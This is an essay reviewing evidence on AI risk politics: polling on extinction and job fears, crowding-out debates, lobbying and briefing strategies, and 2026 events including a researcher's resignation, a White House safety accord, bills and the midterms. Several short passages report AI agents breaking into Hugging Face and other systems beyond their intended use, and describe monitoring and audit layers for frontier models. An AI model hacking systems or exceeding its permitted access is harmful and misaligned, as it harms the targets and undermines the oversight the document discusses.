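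*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay by someone who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, treats these results as proof that the distraction claim is false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, is more careful, accepting the results as evidence about individuals but leaving open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

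### Did worries rise together?

Polls since 2025 mostly show fears about different AI risks rising at the same time. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. Over the same months, the share very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about people depending too much on technology rose from 45% to 50%.

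The main exception was jobs. In June 2025, 31% of American workers thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48% in August 2024. The fall did not last, which weakens the argument that attention to extinction had displaced concern about jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that the share of adults expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71% over two years.

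People who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others too. In a September 2026 CBS News poll, those who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. This fits a theory that psychologists call affect generalisation, in which worry about one threat increases worry about others.

Talk of extinction could still have drawn attention away from other risks. AI became more capable and more prominent in the news during these years, which could have raised every worry at once, and fear of job loss might have risen further without that talk. The polls do show, however, that people who start to fear extinction don't all stop worrying about work.

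### Do AI risks share one budget of attention?

Attention seems to be more limited than worry, so an AI risk that gains attention may take it from other AI risks or from other subjects. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a month, two on extinction and eight on present harms. After a dramatic resignation it runs twenty, eight on extinction and twelve on present harms. Present harms' share of the AI coverage falls from 80% to 60%, but they gain four stories, and the extra space comes from subjects other than AI. If the editor instead keeps the total at ten and gives six stories to extinction, present harms drop from eight stories to four.

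Newspapers can usually expand their coverage of a subject readers care about, but a committee that will deal with one AI bill this year, or a report with a fixed length, can cover only so much. When Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second International AI Safety Report to frontier risks, they left out bias and privacy.

At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt mainly with dangers related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues defend this emphasis by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming because countries can deal with air pollution or habitat loss separately. This division of labour is reasonable if governments do address present harms elsewhere.

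The evidence on news coverage is thin. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins when they write that alarmist coverage of AI often discusses existential risk. The headlines show what editors printed, but not which stories they dropped to make room. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search data showing that interest in AI ethics and related harms grew or stayed level as extinction became a bigger topic. This suggests that total attention to AI grew, at least among people who use Google.

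### Does lost attention cost laws or money?

Swoboda and colleagues examined whether the warnings have shifted investment and legislation. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. The editors of Nature would have predicted this growth, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have caused both the investment and the warnings.

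Those who doubt that attention to extinction crowds out present harms also point to laws and orders that dealt with present harms while extinction was in the news. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. If extinction had crowded out present harms in California, he would more likely have signed SB 1047 and vetoed the deepfake bills.

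The veto doesn't clearly show that concern about present harms crowded out concern about extinction. The governor complained that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models, but he also objected that it would burden the state's AI companies, and he could have signed it as well as the deepfake bills. Competition between bills is more likely in the legislature, where passing one may use up time needed for another.

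*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated, though the committee would not rule out a catastrophe. It warned that these fears must not divert policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

Funding for work on present harms did not collapse either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years (about $114,000 a year). In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year). The foundation's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year.

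These are only two recipients of one foundation's money, and foundations plan grants months in advance. Crowding out is also unlikely to show up in Ford's grants, because other donors fund much of the work on extinction. A fixed budget that covers both kinds of risk, such as a government testing body's, would be a better test.

Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Their few examples also can't show what governments would have done without warnings about extinction. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent loss of control, so an engineer who spends a month on it has a month less to work on loss of control.

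### The cost of a second cause

Even if attention were unlimited, a campaigner might lose credibility by taking up several causes. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She warns Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her audience would wonder whether the asteroid was a real threat if she had time for zoning.

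The essay accepts that AI safety has to be political, since it involves regulation and treaties. It objects to advocates voicing unrelated opinions, for example on immigration or the Middle East, because each one puts off some listeners who might have agreed about AI, which harms the whole movement. It recommends that organisations stay non-partisan, that prominent people keep their other causes private, and that the movement recruit allies in both parties.

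The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became a partisan issue in the United States despite its universal message. But the author also blames industries that spent heavily to make the issue look left-wing, and remedies such as regulation that already appealed to the left. More disciplined activists could not have changed either. One reader offered a counterexample in the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman, who posts about dozens of subjects and clearly still takes climate change seriously. The author replied that Stallman's behaviour had repeatedly damaged his own causes.

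AI safety is at risk of becoming a partisan issue. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

The second-cause argument applies much less to present harms from AI. Someone who warns about both deepfakes and extinction is still talking about AI, often about the same companies and the same lack of oversight. An audience might still doubt a speaker who says AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and then spends most of the speech on electricity bills. The speaker could address that doubt by explaining how the two are connected.

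### Present harms as a route to larger ones

Supporters of broad engagement think that concern about other AI harms can lead people to worry about extinction. Alex McCoy told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are "symptoms", and that the disease is a group of billionaires and executives whom nobody can hold to account. In McCoy's view, people who care about extinction are trying to treat the same disease. Transformer adds that extinction already comes last among the public's concerns about AI, so people worried about it may need allies to get it onto the agenda at all.

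There is also a technical case for treating the risks together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can worsen other threats to humanity. If fake videos destroyed people's trust in health officials, for example, a government would find it harder to contain an engineered pandemic. Work on disinformation would then reduce existential risk a little, even if that was not its aim.

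People who worry about a smaller AI danger may not go on to worry about a larger one. Annenberg's polls found that opposition to local data centres rose over four months of 2026 while views of AI in general barely changed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the same pattern among the 1,241 people who answered both polls, so their opposition to data centres had not spread to AI in general, at least by that summer.

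Engagious's focus groups that summer went better, but their script led participants from discussing jobs and children to discussing catastrophe. A planning meeting about a data centre is unlikely to do that.

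## Is broad public engagement necessary to change AI policy?

The case for broad engagement depends on public worry about AI, whatever its cause, changing what governments and companies do. Its supporters also claim that quieter methods won't be enough. That claim is harder to defend than the claim that public support helps, because a few strong rules achieved through quieter methods would refute it.

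### The argument for necessity

Officials who want to keep their jobs pay attention to issues that could lose them votes. When few voters follow an issue, most of the people who get involved have money at stake, and they usually get what they want. Strong rules would cost AI companies a great deal, so the companies will fight them, and they have more at stake and more to spend than the groups trying to restrain them. Only a large number of voters can outweigh their influence.

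Suppose a member of Congress represents 300,000 voters, of whom 70% favour compulsory testing of AI systems and 30% oppose it. If 2% on each side would switch their vote over the issue, backing the rule gains the member 4,200 votes and loses 1,800, a net gain of 2,400. An industry group that opposes the rule and can move 6,000 votes through advertising outweighs that gain. If AI becomes important enough to voters that 10% on each side would switch, the net gain is 12,000, and the member does better by defying the group, even though no voter has changed their mind about testing.

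Campaigners also argue that working through insiders has been tried and has failed. The magazine Transformer concluded in spring 2026 that the field's reliance on a few well-connected experts was not working. Alex McCoy of Humans First told the magazine that AI safety "will never have more power than the industry's hard power" unless it allies with groups of voters. But a strategy that has failed for three years may still succeed later, and mass campaigns on AI are too recent to have a better record.

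### What political scientists have found

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls the politics of obscure issues "quiet politics". For *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied European and Japanese rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters cared about these rules, and managers generally got what they wanted. Legislators and reporters deferred to them on a technical subject, and managers helped with much of the drafting. Managers had less success on executive pay, because voters were angry about it and politicians could gain by opposing them.

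AI policy could easily become what Culpepper calls quiet politics, because the companies know far more about their systems than any legislator does. His work gives good reason to expect the companies to do well when the public pays little attention. It is weaker evidence that the public will win once it does pay attention, because that attention removes the companies' usual advantage but doesn't produce a workable rule.

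Governments often follow public opinion. Sociologist Paul Burstein's review of published research, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases studied, and more strongly on salient issues. He later argued that such estimates were too high, because researchers mostly study issues prominent enough for pollsters to ask about. Both points support the campaigners' case for broad engagement, since they imply that opinion has the least effect on issues the public doesn't notice.

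*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is evidence against the view that public opinion drives policy. It compared what typical voters, affluent voters and interest groups wanted on 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. After controlling for the preferences of the other two groups, it found that typical voters had almost no influence. Even changes that 80% of the public wanted happened only about 43% of the time. Critics replied that typical and affluent voters agreed on about nine proposals in ten, which makes it very hard to tell whose wishes counted, and that when the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way only slightly more than half the time.

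The Economist reported in October 2026 that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted the development of powerful AI slowed or halted (reprinted in Hindustan Times as *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI*). Gilens and Page's findings suggest that a policy with that much support has less than an even chance of being adopted. But they averaged over all kinds of issues, so their result can't show what happens when voters care a lot about an issue.

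Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak link between which side had more resources and which side won. On most of the issues, policy had not changed four years later, because defenders of existing law had a large advantage. This puts people who want strong AI rules at a disadvantage, since American law places few limits on AI companies and the companies mostly need to keep it that way.

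### Who has more to spend?

Supporters of AI regulation outspent their opponents in the 2026 midterms. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV Profit, reports that Public First, a network that backs candidates who favour stricter AI rules, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, its anti-regulation rival, spent at least $54 million.

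This doesn't show that safety groups can match the industry, because Public First's backers included Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei. If Anthropic ever wants weaker rules than the campaigners do, they may lose both its money and its support. Counting donors' other contributions also changes the comparison. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million.

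### Dangers that officials handled quietly

People who prefer to persuade officials point to biological weapons and asteroids, two threats to humanity that governments dealt with although hardly any voters demanded it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and governments began signing a treaty to ban them in 1972. Congress asked NASA to look for dangerous asteroids in the 1990s, and in 2022 the agency crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to change its orbit.

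The public played some part in both cases. In 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and the outcry put all of America's chemical and biological weapons under scrutiny. Public attention also helped asteroid searches after a comet hit Jupiter in 1994. But neither issue featured in elections, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, did more than public pressure to end the American biological weapons programme.

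Like asteroid defence, giving up biological weapons required little sacrifice, whereas halting the most advanced AI would require much more. Nixon's advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret programme, so countries could also secretly violate a treaty on AI.

Controls on AI chips are a closer comparison. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, which cost Nvidia a lot of business. Few voters had asked for this, so officials can evidently impose a costly rule on an AI company without a popular movement behind them. But they can also relax it quietly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its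 H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Pressure to tighten the controls returned in November 2026, when the subject became front-page news.

Some states have also regulated the most advanced AI without a mass campaign. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Supporters of the necessity argument can answer that these laws are mild and that their argument concerns strong ones. That is partly fair, but if they call every rule won without a mass campaign weak, no evidence could refute the argument.

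### Briefing legislators directly

The US Congress has 535 voting members and the British House of Commons has 650. A small organisation can meet a large share of either within a year or two, whereas changing public opinion may take decades. The faster route is attractive if AI will soon be able to do most of the work of improving itself.

ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, meets British parliamentarians to explain why many experts think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and asks them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from Superintelligence* (2025), by a ControlAI staff member, reports that few of the lawmakers knew much about the subject beforehand. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed the campaign.

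That is an impressive result for a few staff, and it suggests that many legislators were unaware of the danger rather than hostile to the subject. But a backbencher risks little by signing a statement. Labour had promised before the 2024 election to regulate the most powerful models, but its government had still not introduced a bill by the time ControlAI passed 100 supporters. Ministers had heard the arguments, but they also wanted AI investment, and 100 signatures, mostly from people outside the cabinet, did little to change that.

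A briefing can give officials a reason to act, and the need to win elections gives them an incentive to do so. ControlAI seems to accept that both matter, since it also helps members of the public write to their representatives. Nobody has run an experiment to separate the two effects by briefing some legislators, organising letters to others, doing both for a third group, and comparing how they vote.

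### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI. Large technology companies had lobbied for the ban, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow them down. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, even though it had looked like a typical case of quiet politics, a technical clause in a bill hundreds of pages long.

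AI companies lost their fight for a federal ban on state AI regulation even though AI was not a major issue for voters. Most of the resistance came from people who already held office or ran organisations. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban, and so did 17 Republican governors, who did not want to lose their powers. Child-safety groups and musicians also opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, is home to the Nashville music industry and had a new law against using AI to copy a singer's voice. She negotiated a softer version of the ban with Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, then abandoned it the day before the vote.

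The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Once it was clear that the ban would fail, they had no reason to go on record for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Opponents also had an easier task than passing a law, because they were defending the status quo. Despite the vote, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

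So the vote supports part of the broad-engagement view. Worries about children and musicians helped to build a wide coalition that beat the companies, while warnings of extinction played little part. But the coalition was wide mainly because many kinds of organisation joined it, and it did not need millions of worried voters.

### What was already under way in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and his post drew over 100 million views within days. Several things were already under way, so the post may not account for everything that followed.

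In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called in June for slowing or suspending development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help slow automated AI development. On the Sunday before Coxon left, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”* (RMF24).

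Congressional committees had also approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits and report incidents. None had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Coxon said these developments gave him hope. RMF24 reports that he thought alarming incidents such as the July break-in made regulation more likely. Mint reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared that competitive pressure would force it to cut corners as the race went on. He called for companies to coordinate and said that a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary.

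### What the companies did

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) sets out his plan, which has three parts:

- Companies at the frontier of AI should give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, with desks, badges and laptops.
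- The US government should consider antitrust waivers, so that American companies can agree safety standards without breaking competition law.
- Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies do not speed up while American ones hold back.

Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right.

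Public attention probably explains the timing of Amodei's essay better than its content. He is unlikely to have written a three-part plan from nothing in four days, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Amodei based his argument on the Hugging Face attack, which he said nobody should dismiss as a one-off, and on his fear that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. But a former employee had just accused him, in front of a huge audience, of gambling with people's lives, which gave him a strong reason to publish quickly.

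Only the part about evaluators was binding, and it did not by itself slow anything down. OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that the company had to make a confident case for safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". No executive came much closer to naming public worry as a reason.

### The White House accord

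Public fear of AI surprised the White House. The Los Angeles Times' *As vote nears, Trump’s AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026) reports that Trump worried in private that hysteria over AI could jolt a stock market that depends heavily on the industry. The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026) reports that his pollster, Tony Fabrizio, warned candidates in a leaked memo that unqualified support for more data centres was "a losing position". Trump still dismissed the danger in public. He also rejected proposals for a global agreement on restricting AI just before the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington, though the two countries set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

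On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with Brockman for OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to four layers of checks: monitoring their models during training and use, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, hiring an outside auditor to test it again, and putting an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

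*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Without those fears, a president who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier would have had little reason to hold the meeting. The break-ins shaped part of the accord, under which companies must make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them.

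The accord shows the limits of public pressure, although people who think broad public engagement is necessary could call it a success. A government that wants to calm voters without restraining an industry can hold a ceremony. The managers Culpepper describes benefited from informal rules they had helped to write, and AI companies may also benefit from the accord's informal rules.

The accord later gained some substance. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year. Officials who want to can sometimes make a vague promise firmer after voters have stopped paying attention.

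### What happened in Congress

Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that within a week of the warnings, politicians from both parties were promoting AI legislation together. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI systems. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill, written with a Republican, that would make companies build a "kill switch" into their systems. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, championed the broader FRONTIER Act.

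Most of these proposals predated the resignation, and Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced theirs a year earlier. Their letter to congressional leaders said the "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public systems had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. As with the companies, the incidents provided the evidence, and the uproar gave legislators a reason to use it before an election.

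None of this produced a law before the midterms:

- On 13 September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He then signalled that the House would not act before leaving for a six-week recess.
- On 16 September the time for Congress to act before the election had essentially run out, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.
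- On 29 September talks between Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill, as Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported. Cruz said that committee action would have to wait until after the election.
- By 1 October a Republican objection had blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, though two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax office, passed (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

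Legislation can fail even on an issue that nearly everyone agrees on. The House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to stop data centres from raising household energy costs, but the Senate vote was 57 to 43, short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains that the bill only required state regulators to consider protections, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "totally optional". Each party had a reason to appear concerned about data centres and a reason to deny the other a victory just before an election. Public attention made politicians want to take a position on data centres, which is easier than passing a law.

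The bills that followed the election were stronger. Hashim and colleagues compared the three main ones on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the White House had been trying to do so a year earlier.

| Bill | How it works | Support |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations verify models, with no binding federal safety standards | Trahan, without Obernolte so far |
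| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet federal standards | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties without being instructed to. But most of it would take effect 18 months after becoming law, which means mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027 and Trump signed it at once. Given how quickly AI is improving, a law won in that way might take effect after the danger it was meant to prevent.

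### What the midterms changed

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is much higher than other polls of salience have found, partly because the figure combines AI with data centres and "crucial" with "major".

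AI probably did not decide the election. The economy mattered more to voters, and Democrats won in so many places that one could credit almost any issue they had mentioned. But the results showed politicians that taking the AI industry's money is dangerous. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the political funds of the cryptocurrency and AI industries had spent $250 million, and that most of the money spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of them held safe seats. Its rival, Public First, backed 17 and 10 won.

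Money still mattered when few people were paying attention. In a June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat, Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But Brockman then withdrew a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by autumn the pro-industry funds had changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

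The best evidence that voters can outweigh donors comes from candidates the donors backed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another main beneficiary of its spending, called for "federal guardrails". Both took these positions even though AI was not the public's top concern.

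The new Democratic majorities still can't pass strong rules alone. Democrats need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), they will find this difficult, partly because Congress moves more slowly than AI. They also have to agree among themselves, and incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

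### Voters got further on data centres

Public pressure changed policy quickly on one AI issue, data centres. More than 40 local ballot measures to restrict them passed in November. Politicians had started changing their positions months earlier, as Cupp describes in *Trump on wrong side of AI issue*. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, was promoting new data centres in February but had signed an order restraining them by late summer. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, welcomed a $40 billion investment from Google in 2025 but paused approvals for about 1,800 projects in September 2026. He still lost to a Democrat who had campaigned on voters' unease about data centres.

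These decisions were binding, and nobody managed to get a binding decision on extinction risk. Voters could see a data centre, knew whom to blame for it and could often vote on it directly. None of this was true of superintelligence, which a town council can't ban. So broad pressure worked best where people needed little explanation from experts, but the resulting decisions did not directly address the danger that experts such as Coxon feared. A shortage of data centres might slow AI a little, but Trump suggested that companies would build elsewhere.

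### An expert started it

The surge of September 2026 does not fit neatly into either view, because a specialist set it off by addressing the general public. Coxon had trained AI models at both companies he accused. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed him the next day and added that the company did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe. Readers responded to the authority of people who had worked on the systems, and an activist who wrote the same words would have reached far fewer of them.

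Authority alone was not enough, however. Jan Leike had led safety work at OpenAI, a more senior post than Coxon's, yet his resignation in 2024 drew a small fraction of the attention that Coxon's did. By the time Coxon left, AI had become much more capable and AI agents had attacked real companies. His departure also came in the same week that Anthropic disclosed a fourth such incident, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. An expert's warning and a public event were probably both needed to draw that attention, so it is difficult to say what a campaign could have achieved without either.

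Supporters of the expert-led view usually imagine that experts agree on a priority and advise officials, and that the public hears about it afterwards. Coxon went to the public first, without waiting for experts to agree. The message that spread was that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is much more alarming than the typical estimate in surveys of researchers. Broad engagement in this case began with the judgement of one expert and the colleagues who backed him, and the wider field had no chance to weigh in.

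Experts then strongly influenced what politicians proposed. Voters told pollsters that they worried about hacking and jobs, but the SAFE AI Act limits how fast AI can improve and how far it can improve itself, ideas that had circulated among specialists for years. Public attention gave politicians a reason to take up these ideas. If specialists had not already worked out what to ask for, legislators in a hurry would probably have picked something easier, as the House did when it passed optional rules on the energy costs of data centres.

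## Can a mass campaign do harm?

In autumn 2026, public pressure got companies and politicians to act, though mostly by making promises. A campaign can achieve this and still leave AI safety worse off if it ties the cause to badly designed laws, one political party or people who throw firebombs.

The fullest warning is Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). Leicht argued that most people already leaned towards regulating AI, and that organisers were more likely to waste that sympathy than add to it.

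### Demands that go out of date

Leicht argues that people who join a movement commit to a vague idea and a few specific demands, and judge the movement by whether it wins those demands. Changing a demand feels like betrayal and can split the group. But useful demands on AI change as the technology does. Suppose a movement had formed in 2023 to stop anyone using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. Developers have since got much of their progress from extra training after the main run, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A model under the limit could now be more dangerous than one over it, but the movement would still be demanding the same limit.

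In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Anyone can now download a model better than GPT-4 for free.

But mass movements have also helped to win laws that regulators can update. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and Congress passed the Clean Air Act that December. The act told the EPA to set limits on pollutants, and Congress later required the agency to review those limits every five years. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute to identify the most capable models, but lets the European Commission change it.

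Leicht would probably answer that a review clause is too small a demand to rally a crowd. He thinks the same of what AI safety groups usually ask for, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union succeeded by uniting people with very different grievances behind one big demand, and he wrote that AI safety had nothing as ambitious. That wasn't quite right even then, since MIRI had been calling for an international halt since 2024. A halt is simple enough for a placard and wouldn't go out of date with each new training method. Leicht rejects it anyway, and in the subtitle of a March 2026 essay on his blog he calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" (Leicht (2026), in *Threading the Needle*).

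In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht argues that public attention is good at blocking policies, such as the federal ban on state AI laws that the Senate removed in 2025, because opponents only have to agree on what they dislike. Writing a law is harder, and a rough law on the most advanced AI might do more harm than good. For example, heavy restrictions on releasing models could lead companies to keep their best systems for internal use, where outsiders see even less of them. His argument is therefore strongest against campaigns for detailed rules. He would rather officials and companies settled such rules before voters noticed the subject.

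Leicht admits that this delays the public's say, and writes that the democratic objection "keeps me up, too". He answers that voters can judge their representatives on the results. That works when the next Congress can undo a mistake, but much less well when the mistake is irreversible.

Judging by his published work, Leicht has not changed his mind about mass movements since Jacob Coxon's resignation. A week after it, Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that a slowdown requires the industry to agree on what counts as a slower pace, someone to check that companies comply, and the government to remove legal obstacles and bind any company that refuses. All of this is work for specialists. In April, Leicht had written that reasonable progress on safety cooperation came from meetings "far away from public attention". Yet the companies' near-consensus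 on slowing down appeared four days after Coxon's post, which had drawn over 100 million views.

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht also makes a concession to campaigners by advising both sides to treat populism as a reason to compromise early, since a company that blocks mild rules now may face much harsher ones later. The threat of harsher rules only works if the company believes somebody might impose them.

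### A danger nobody can see shrinking

Road safety campaigners can count deaths. If seat belt laws stop bringing the number down, campaigners can move on to car design or speed limits, and their supporters can see why. Leicht points out that AI safety has no such number, so a movement could drift for years without its members noticing.

Suppose a campaign halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without one rises from 82% to 90%. A decade without a catastrophe is likely either way, so nobody could tell from it whether the campaign had worked.

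Campaigners might also celebrate a change that makes matters worse. If companies stopped releasing their most powerful models to the public, it would look like a victory, but they might keep using those models to build stronger ones.

The history of nuclear testing supports Leicht here. In the 1950s and early 1960s people protested against radioactive fallout, which scientists could measure in milk and children's teeth. The 1963 test ban treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere. The United States then carried out more tests underground than it had conducted in total before the treaty, and the superpowers kept building warheads. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), described how public concern fell after the treaty, though the danger of war remained. But the protests did stop most of the fallout, and the mass movement that returned in the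 1980s had a better measure to focus on, the number of weapons.

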